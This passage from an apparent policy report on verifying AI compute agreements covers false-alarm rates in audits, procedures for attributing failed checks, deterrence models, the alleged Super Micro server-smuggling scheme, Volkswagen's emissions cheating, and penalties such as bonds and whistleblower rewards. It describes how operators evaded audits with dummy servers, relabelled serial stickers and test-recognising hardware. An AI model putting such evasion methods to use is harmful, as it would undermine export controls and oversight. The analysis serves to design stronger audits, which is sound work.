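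For training, the operator can instead force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown is much greater when several chips share the work of a single layer, because the available settings cut the speed of communication between them by 64% to 89%. A custom program might avoid most of this loss.

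Even an exact rerun will sometimes fail to match the original result when nobody cheated, because chips occasionally return a wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list how to distinguish it from cheating as an unsolved problem.

### Ten alarms without any cheating

If 1 in 1,000 honest records fails its check, an auditor who checks 10,000 records in a month should expect about ten false alarms from an honest operator. The chance of no alarms is about 1 in 22,000, so a month without any would be a reason to test the equipment.

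If the operator has falsified 0.01% of its records, the sample will contain about one false record. If the check always catches it, the auditor will have 11 alarms, of which ten are false alarms. The probability that any given alarm indicates cheating is then only 9%.

A second check, if it is independent, would eliminate nearly all the false alarms. Each of the ten innocent records has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing again, so on average only 0.01 of them would, and an alarm confirmed by both checks is about 99% likely to be real. But some innocent faults will affect both checks. For example, if the operator's software recorded the wrong number of simultaneous requests, every rerun based on that number may fail. If a tenth of innocent failures have such lasting causes, about one false alarm will remain alongside the real one, so an alarm confirmed by both checks has only about a 50% chance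 of being real.

The second check therefore has to avoid whatever might have gone wrong in the first:

| Failed check | Possible innocent cause | Independent second check |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data do not match the hash | Damaged storage drive | Backup copy from another drive |
| Rerun gives a different result | Rounding, a wrong entry in the record, or a chip error | Rerun on other hardware, with settings taken from separate logs |
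| Broken seal | Repair or rough handling | Camera footage and a repair log whose hash the verifier already has |
| Missing chip | Repair or a mistake in the register | Signed challenge, then production of the chip within two days |

A hash mismatch is the hardest failure for an operator to excuse. A genuine backup will match the hash, and nobody can forge one that does. If the operator keeps three copies, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damage, it will lose all three for only about one record in a billion. The verifier can therefore require backups and hold the operator responsible for missing data. A failed rerun is much more ambiguous because it can happen even when the operator has kept its records perfectly.

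### Excuses and false accusations

Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling a malfunction from an evasion attempt. A covert adversary will prefer violations that look like accidents. It might keep a few defective chips in storage and blame them when a rerun fails, or arrange for a drive to break down after learning which records the verifier has chosen.

Such excuses weaken deterrence. In the earlier example with a gain of 100 and a penalty of 200, the detection probability had to exceed one third. If the verifier accepts half of all excuses and the operator then keeps its gain, only half of the detections lead to a penalty, so the verifier has to detect more than two thirds of violations. If it accepts more than two thirds of excuses, even detecting every violation won't deter the operator.

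Treating every failed check as cheating would be worse. With ten false alarms a month, the verifier would accuse a compliant operator 120 times a year. No government would stay in such an agreement for long. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

### From a failed check to a finding

When Shavit's cluster outputs "failed", an investigation follows, but the paper doesn't specify how to conduct it. Cankaya doesn't either, but insists that the parties agree in advance on a procedure that ends by attributing the failure to error or malice. The procedure should begin with steps that disclose little and require more disclosure only if the failure persists. The deadlines below are illustrative.

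The auditor first repeats the check within two days, using a fresh copy of the data and different equipment. In the earlier example, this would clear about nine of the ten innocent alarms. The operator doesn't have to explain the cleared alarms, but the auditor records them so that both sides can see which equipment fails most often.

If the failure persists, the auditor spends the next five days checking perhaps 300 more records from the same chip, the same job and the same week. If all the new failures come from one chip, a hardware fault is likely. If they come from 64 chips working on the same job, separate hardware faults are unlikely. A software error could still be the cause, but it should then also affect other jobs that used the same software.

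The auditor next seals and examines the suspected device, and ten days might be enough for this. The auditor can run calculations with known answers on the chip and see whether the errors return. Some faults appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy load, so the test should recreate the original conditions. If the chip passes, a laboratory can look for signs of tampering. If a record is missing, the auditor examines the storage drive instead.

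The operator then has 14 days to explain the failure. The auditor must be able to test the explanation, and it must fit the logs whose hashes the verifier received before the failure. "A technician replaced the drive on 3 May" is useful if the repair log and camera footage support it, but "Our systems are complex" is too vague to test. An operator that needs to protect a trade secret can present its evidence inside the auditing environment.

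These steps add up to 31 days, more than a quarter of the 116 days that 1,000 H100s would need for a training run of 10^25 operations. An operator could therefore use the investigation to gain time. If the wider sample strengthens the evidence of a violation, the verifier should be able to suspend the affected job while the remaining steps continue.

A panel that includes both sides and neutral experts could then make one of three findings. A *technical fault* carries no penalty, but the operator must fix the cause. A *procedural violation* is more serious, such as losing all copies of a record or missing the deadline, and the panel doesn't have to prove intent. A *substantive violation*, the most serious finding, means the evidence shows forbidden work or deliberate tampering. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could also define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation.

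The penalty for a procedural violation can't be much smaller than the penalty for what it might conceal. If the penalty is 200 for a forbidden run and only 20 for a lost record, a cheating operator will lose the record on purpose. With a gain of 100, the detection probability needed to deter cheating then rises from 33% to 83%, even if the operator forfeits the gain when caught. A fair agreement could make up for this severity by giving operators cheap ways to avoid accidental losses, such as storing an encrypted backup with a neutral party.

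### A limit on tolerated faults

An operator could still find a believable excuse for each failure. The parties should therefore limit how many failures can go unexplained or have only a plausible explanation. They should base that limit on a trial period in which both sides watch the equipment and know that nobody is cheating.

Suppose the trial shows that one innocent fault a month, or 12 a year, survives the second check. If the limit is 20 a year, an honest operator will exceed it by chance about once in 85 years. If an operator falsifies 0.02% of its records, the monthly sample of 10,000 will contain about two false ones. The expected yearly total then rises to 36, and the operator has a more than 99% chance of exceeding the limit, even if the auditor has accepted every excuse.

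Exceeding the limit should shift the burden of proof to the operator, but it shouldn't count as proof of cheating, because a bad batch of chips could have the same effect. The verifier could run more audits at the operator's expense, suspend the least reliable machines, and treat further unexplained failures as procedural violations. Honest operators would then have a reason to replace faulty equipment promptly.

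The limit still leaves some room for cheating. An operator that falsified 0.005% of its records would expect 18 faults a year and stay within the limit about three times in four. If the records are spread evenly over its 100,000 chips, that share is the work of only five chips. A higher rate of innocent faults would leave more room, so an operator that wants to cheat has a reason to make the equipment seem unreliable during the trial. The verifier should compare the results with those of other operators and lower the limit as the technology improves.

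The number of faults in the verifier's own equipment also needs an agreed limit. Cankaya points out that a device in the auditing environment could be rigged to give a different result from the others whenever a particular bit of the operator's secret data is 1. The check would then produce no verdict, which would reveal that bit to the verifier. One bit is usually harmless, but thousands of such faults could reveal an encryption key, so the operator should be able to stop the checks and have the verifier's device examined once the limit is exceeded.

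## Deterring large commercial operators

A large company should be easier to deter than a smuggler with a rented office, because it has shareholders to answer to and executives who can go to prison. But it can gain much more by cheating. In a New York criminal case involving people linked to such a company, prosecutors have described in detail how they think the accused got past the audits.

### The Super Micro case

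Super Micro is a publicly traded California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to it with conspiring to send such servers to China without a licence. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant.

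According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The $2.5 billion covers all of the buyer's purchases, and the department values the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone at $510 million or more. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies the buyer as a Thai company and the recipient as Alibaba, which denies receiving the banned hardware.

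The Wire China calculates that the buyer provided one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. As the buyer's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

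Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The four counts are conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea doesn't prove the case against the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court.

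Super Micro maintains that the alleged conduct broke its rules. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that an inquiry led by independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme. The company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies. It has also received subpoenas from a federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

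In a separate, smaller case, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), although Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight. The accused include two people from Super Micro and an Nvidia manager, also surnamed Chang. Prosecutors allege that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia as a company, and Super Micro says it is not a target, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

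The Taiwanese prosecutors also describe a rule requiring company staff to visit any client buying more than eight of these servers. Exactly eight went through Japan, though that may be a coincidence.

### Which checks the dummies could pass

The New York scheme allegedly got through several checks, according to the indictment as described in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). In late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor employed by Super Micro to inspect the buyer. In August 2025, a stricter audit covered 2,107 units in three warehouses, which Sun and Chang had allegedly filled with non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 people, with forklift operators and a shuttle bus. Prosecutors allege that a Super Micro compliance worker was elsewhere during the audit, at entertainment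 paid for by the buyer.

A separate company inquiry in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at Super Micro had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. According to the dates in the court records, the alleged scheme was already under way at the time.

The US Commerce Department sent its own inspector in December 2025. According to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker before the visit using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummies and their boxes. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the inspector as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm. Prosecutors say this was an attempt to pass the inspection, and they brought charges three months later.

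Comparing the seller's records with the buyer's would not have exposed the scheme, because people on both sides allegedly falsified them. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers would also have failed, but an auditor who powered up a dummy would have known at once that it was fake. Even if only a tenth of the 2,107 units had been dummies, testing 22 at random would have given about a 90% chance of finding one. A warehouse may not have enough power for an AI server, so the auditor might have needed to take the chosen machines to a data centre.

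A remote identity check would have found no working chips in the warehouses, although the buyer could have claimed it hadn't installed them yet. A deadline for each chip's first reply would have removed that excuse. The buyer would also have struggled to meet random return requests, since it would have had only two days to bring servers back from China.

The data-centre leases were another weak point. If each of the 2,107 units held eight H100-class chips, the chips alone would have drawn about 12 megawatts. An auditor could have asked the landlord and the electricity company whether the site had that much power capacity, or checked satellite images for signs of it.

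### How many chips it pays to cheat with

The condition for deterrence set out earlier takes the size of the violation as given, but an operator can choose it. The following model is an illustration made up for this purpose and does not come from the published literature. Let v be the number of chips the operator cheats with, g its gain per chip, and s the chance that an auditor checks any given chip while the violation lasts. (Earlier formulas used v and s for other quantities.) Defeating the hardware costs K once. Assume for now that every check works, that one discovery exposes the whole scheme, and that the operator then loses its gain but pays no penalty. Its expected profit is:

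v·g·(1 − s)^v − K

One more chip raises the possible gain by a fraction 1/v and lowers the chance of escape by a fraction s. The two effects balance when v is about 1/s. At that point the operator has a 37% chance of escaping, and its expected gain before paying K is about g/(e·s), where e is roughly 2.718. Cheating therefore doesn't pay at any size if:

K > g/(e·s)

Suppose each chip brings a gain of $20,000 and the auditor checks 1% of chips:

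| Chips used for cheating | Chance of escaping | Expected gain before paying K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | $181,000 |
| 50 | 61% | $605,000 |
| 100 | 37% | $732,000 |
| 300 | 5% | $294,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Less than $1,000 |

The formula gives a threshold of about $740,000, slightly above the exact maximum in the table. If the auditor checks only 0.3% of chips, the threshold rises to about $2.5 million, and the operator does best by cheating with about 333 chips. Fleet size doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how many checks the auditor needs to reach a given s.

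Solving the formula for s gives the number of audits a given piece of hardware needs. If defeating the hardware costs $10 million, s has to be only 0.074%. For the operator with 100,000 chips, that is 74 random checks during the violation. This small number depends heavily on the assumptions.

A fixed fine of $1 million on discovery lowers the threshold for K from $740,000 to about $210,000 and reduces the most profitable violation from 100 chips to about 50. With a fixed fine of $2 million, cheating with even one chip has a negative expected value, so K can be zero.

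A fine that grows with the violation, such as $60,000 per chip (twice a purchase price of $30,000), is severe for a large violation but small for a minor one. If the hardware costs nothing to defeat, the operator would do best by cheating with 14 chips, for an expected gain of about $133,000. Fourteen chips matter little for training a large model, but many small operators might make the same calculation. A fixed minimum fine would deter them.

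If auditors recognise only half of the altered chips they check, and the misses are independent, s is effectively halved and the threshold doubles to about $1.5 million. If there is instead a 20% chance that the operator has a trick that fools every check, it has at least a 20% chance of keeping its gain however many chips it uses. With 10,000 chips, that chance is worth $40 million, so K would have to exceed that amount.

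Repeated audits help if the violation has to continue through all of them. Four independent rounds, each checking 1% of chips, reduce the threshold to about $184,000. But if the operator sells the chips and moves the money out of reach, discovering the sale later doesn't take away the gain. A fixed fine of $2 million would then leave a profit on any sale of more than 100 chips, even if the verifier discovered every sale. Deterring resale requires a fine that grows with the number of chips, in addition to a fixed minimum.

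### What changes with size

An operator that commits a larger violation can spread the one-off cost of an attack over more chips. An attack that costs $10 million to develop adds $100,000 per chip if used on 100 chips, but only $100 per chip if used on 100,000. A large company may also spend less on developing the attack because it already has engineers and a laboratory.

But at a gain of $20,000 per chip, the $10 million attack only breaks even at 500 chips. If an auditor checks 1% of the fleet, the chance of missing a violation that large is under 1%. Because tampering is expensive, the operator has to cheat on a large scale to profit, and random audits are good at detecting large-scale cheating.

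An operator could avoid this by sharing the attack. Suppose a broker develops it for $10 million and sells it to 100 operators, who each use it on 100 chips. Each operator has a 37% chance of escaping the 1% audit, and together they can expect to gain about $73 million. Each operator's share of the development cost is only $100,000. A verifier that finds one case therefore needs to identify the method and recheck the other operators for it, even if they seem unconnected.

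A larger violation also involves more people. If each of 100 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. For a group of 20, it would be 18%. In practice, these chances aren't independent, and some people, such as a forklift driver who moves sealed boxes, may have nothing to report.

A smaller US case shows how much of a smuggling operation outsiders can witness. Prosecutors accuse a New York man of hiring workers to replace the labels on Nvidia products with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the workers at a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. A second man allegedly helped recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and told them not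 to reveal that the chips were going to China, though any of them could have reported him.

### Penalties in law and in practice

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows heavy penalties for export violations. The maximum civil penalty per violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 (as adjusted for inflation in 2025), whichever is higher, so for a large sale of servers it is twice the value. An individual convicted of a criminal violation faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

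Suppose a seller makes a 50% margin on a forbidden sale and loses that profit if caught. If discovery always brings a fine of twice the sale's value, the single-violation condition gives a threshold of 0.5/(0.5 + 2), so a detection probability above 20% deters the sale. If the expected fine is only a tenth of the sale's value, the probability must exceed 83%. The expected fine could be this low even under present law, for example if only one discovery in 20 led to the full fine and the others led to none.

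Large recent export-control settlements were much more than a tenth of the value of the sales involved. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security fined Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei. In 2025, Cadence settled criminal and civil cases over supplying chip-design software to a Chinese military university. In 2026, Applied Materials settled with the bureau over chip-making equipment for the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

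| Company | Sales involved | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales | Detection probability needed to deter a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | 65% |
| Cadence | About $45 million | About $140 million | 310% | 14% |
| Applied Materials | About $126 million | About $252 million | 200% | 20% |

The last two suggest that the legal maximum is a real threat to companies with assets in the United States. But these are prominent cases that ended in a settlement, so they don't show how often officials miss a violation or close a case with a warning.

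Super Micro has faced much smaller penalties in the past. In 2006, it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. Gerut reports a criminal fine of $150,000 and civil penalties of $125,400 and $179,327, or about $455,000 in total. The sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes," though the present case casts some doubt on that.

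Some fines can't be collected. In 2025, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling charges after they bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China. The US attorney described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Such a company could never pay a fine of twice the value of the transactions, which would be over $320 million.

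Other penalties come years after a case begins. On 24 November 2026, a New York jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiring to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of racketeering and conspiring to obstruct justice. Huawei plans to appeal. The case began in 2018 and the judge will set the penalty in September 2027, according to The Business Times' *Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026). For a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $1 billion fine nine years away is equivalent to paying about $420 million today.

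### Executives, essential firms and lobbying

The analysis so far treats the operator as a single decision-maker, but executives can gain from a violation while the company bears the penalty. Suppose an executive receives a $1 million bonus for a prohibited sale and keeps it even if the company is caught. If the probability of detection is 20%, the executive's personal penalty must be worth more than $5 million to deter the sale. If the company delays the bonus and cancels it on discovery, the threshold falls to $4 million. Delaying bonuses therefore reduces the personal penalty needed but doesn't replace it.

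Owning shares can bring an executive's interests closer to the company's. If an executive holds $400 million of shares, hidden sales that raise the price by 5% earn them $20 million. If exposure instead leaves the price 30% below its original level, they lose $120 million. Counting only the shares, a detection probability above 14% should deter the executive, unless they can sell their shares before anyone finds out.

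The Super Micro case is a reason to doubt that this is enough. Liaw controlled $464 million of the company's shares, according to The Stack. After the indictment, the share price fell 30%, from $30.73 to about $21.60, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. If the charges are true, neither the risk to his shares nor the threat of prison deterred him. Prosecutors also allege that a broker sent him a press release in August 2025 about other chip-smuggling arrests, and that he replied with sobbing-face emojis and carried on. Perhaps he thought the chance of being caught was low. Liaw denies the charges, so any lesson from the case is tentative until the trial.

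The two criminal cases also had different kinds of defendants. In New York, prosecutors charged individuals linked to Super Micro but not the company. The Huawei trial had no individual defendants, as The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) notes, because the United States had dropped its charges against the company's chief financial officer under a deal in 2021. Punishing only individuals may let the company keep the revenue and replace them, while punishing only the company may let the people who made the decision keep their bonuses.

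A verifier may also hesitate to punish a company it depends on. An operator with 100,000 chips may run services for hospitals and government departments, and switching them off would harm people who had nothing to do with the violation. If the operator expects the verifier to leave those services running and impose no other penalty, the penalty in the condition for deterrence is close to zero, whatever the law allows. The verifier needs penalties it would actually impose, such as delaying the operator's next delivery of chips while leaving its existing services running.

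Large operators can also lobby to change the audit rules, which is legal and can cost less than defeating the hardware. In the model above, reducing the share of chips checked from 1% to 0.1% raises the hardware cost needed to deter cheating from $740,000 to $7.4 million. Even honest operators may want fewer audits, because audits interrupt their work. They also know more than the verifier about what audits cost, so their objections deserve a hearing, and a public trial at a few sites could test those objections. Statements alone may be unreliable, since Nvidia reportedly believed in private that chip tracking was feasible while its industry association questioned it in public.

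### Volkswagen's emissions cheating

Volkswagen is a useful comparison because it was a large, respected company that cheated in secret for years. From 2009, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

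A chip operator could alter its chips to behave correctly whenever they receive a standard audit challenge. Volkswagen could similarly prepare its diesel cars for the official laboratory emissions test, which was accurate but predictable. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, a test the company could not have anticipated. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Auditors should therefore vary their tests and sometimes check chips during ordinary work.

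After the researchers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The case supports setting a deadline for explaining failed checks and suggests that withholding approval for new products can work better than arguing about old ones.

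The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, or roughly €2,700 for each car. If cheating had saved an illustrative €300 a car, a detection probability above 10% should have deterred the company. Either its managers thought the risk was lower, or they didn't expect the penalty to be so high. Volkswagen's survival also shows that a government can fine a major employer very heavily without destroying it.

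US courts sentenced a Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. US prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, who denies wrongdoing and has stayed in Germany. The case is also a reason not to rely on employees to report cheating. Outside researchers discovered the excess emissions, and Volkswagen admitted in its US plea agreement that dozens of employees destroyed documents once they expected an investigation.

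### Bonds, chip supply, personal liability and rewards

A *bond* is money that a buyer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the rules. It solves the problem of shell companies, because the verifier already holds the money. Suppose an operator buys 100,000 chips for $3 billion and could make a 50% margin by diverting them. If the chance of detection is 80% and the operator loses the whole gain when caught, the bond must be more than 12.5% of the price, or $375 million, to deter diversion. At 8% annual interest, borrowing that amount costs the operator $30 million a year.

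Better audits allow a smaller bond. At a detection probability of 95%, the bond falls to about $79 million and costs the operator about $6 million a year. Since 84 site visits a year would cost about $250,000 by the earlier estimate, more visits would probably be cheaper for the operator than a larger bond. But if the operator could sell the chips and keep the money after being caught, the bond at a detection probability of 80% would have to be 62.5% of the chips' price, or nearly $1.9 billion. Few honest buyers could afford that. Bonds therefore suit new buyers with few assets best, and the verifier could return the money after several years of successful audits.

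For an established operator, losing access to new chips may be a stronger threat. If the operator replaces its 100,000 chips every four years, it buys 25,000 a year. Halving its deliveries for one year would leave it 12,500 chips short. At the earlier rental price of $2 per chip-hour, those chips could bring in up to $219 million a year. The verifier could impose this penalty without switching off any existing service or having to collect money from a foreign company.

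This threat works only if the operator can't buy chips elsewhere. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and restricted its access to US technology, but Huawei diversified and became important to China's AI plans. Experts quoted in The Business Times think the case did not undermine its business. Nvidia tries to make diversion less rewarding by refusing to service or support diverted chips. That may matter more for the newest systems than for older chips that independent technicians know how to repair.

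Personal liability can deter people who would not be hurt by losing a bond or their supply. The verifier could require a named executive to sign each declaration about the chips and to confirm that sales staff had not overruled a compliance officer's decision to hold a shipment. The signature would make it harder for the executive to claim ignorance. But a company might choose a junior manager to sign and take the blame, so the law should require the signature of someone who controls both sales and compliance. The threat of prison also works only on people whom a court can reach. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the New York charges, and he has still not appeared.

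Whistleblower rewards make it riskier to involve many people in a violation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', a whistleblower would receive at least $25 million. An operator that needed 100 people would have to promise them a total of $2.5 billion to match that reward for each person. Small violations would remain easier to keep secret.

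A reward tied to fines works poorly when the fine is small or cannot be collected. Someone who reported a shell company with no assets might receive nothing. If prosecutors charged only individuals and the court fined them $1 million, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is a lot for a warehouse worker but perhaps too little for an engineer who would lose their career. A fixed minimum reward, paid from a separate fund once investigators had confirmed the report, would cover these cases.

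Rewards will also attract mistaken and malicious reports. A competitor could accuse an honest operator to get that operator's deliveries suspended. The verifier can reduce this risk by treating a report as a reason for a targeted visit and imposing penalties only after finding its own evidence. Workers also need a way to report in their own language and from outside the United States, where much of the packing and installation takes place.

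Of these measures, whistleblower rewards look like the cheapest addition to random audits, because the verifier pays mainly when they work. Bonds help deter buyers with few assets, and delayed deliveries are a credible penalty for companies too important to shut down. Personal liability is needed in both cases, since executives can otherwise move to another company before the penalty is imposed.
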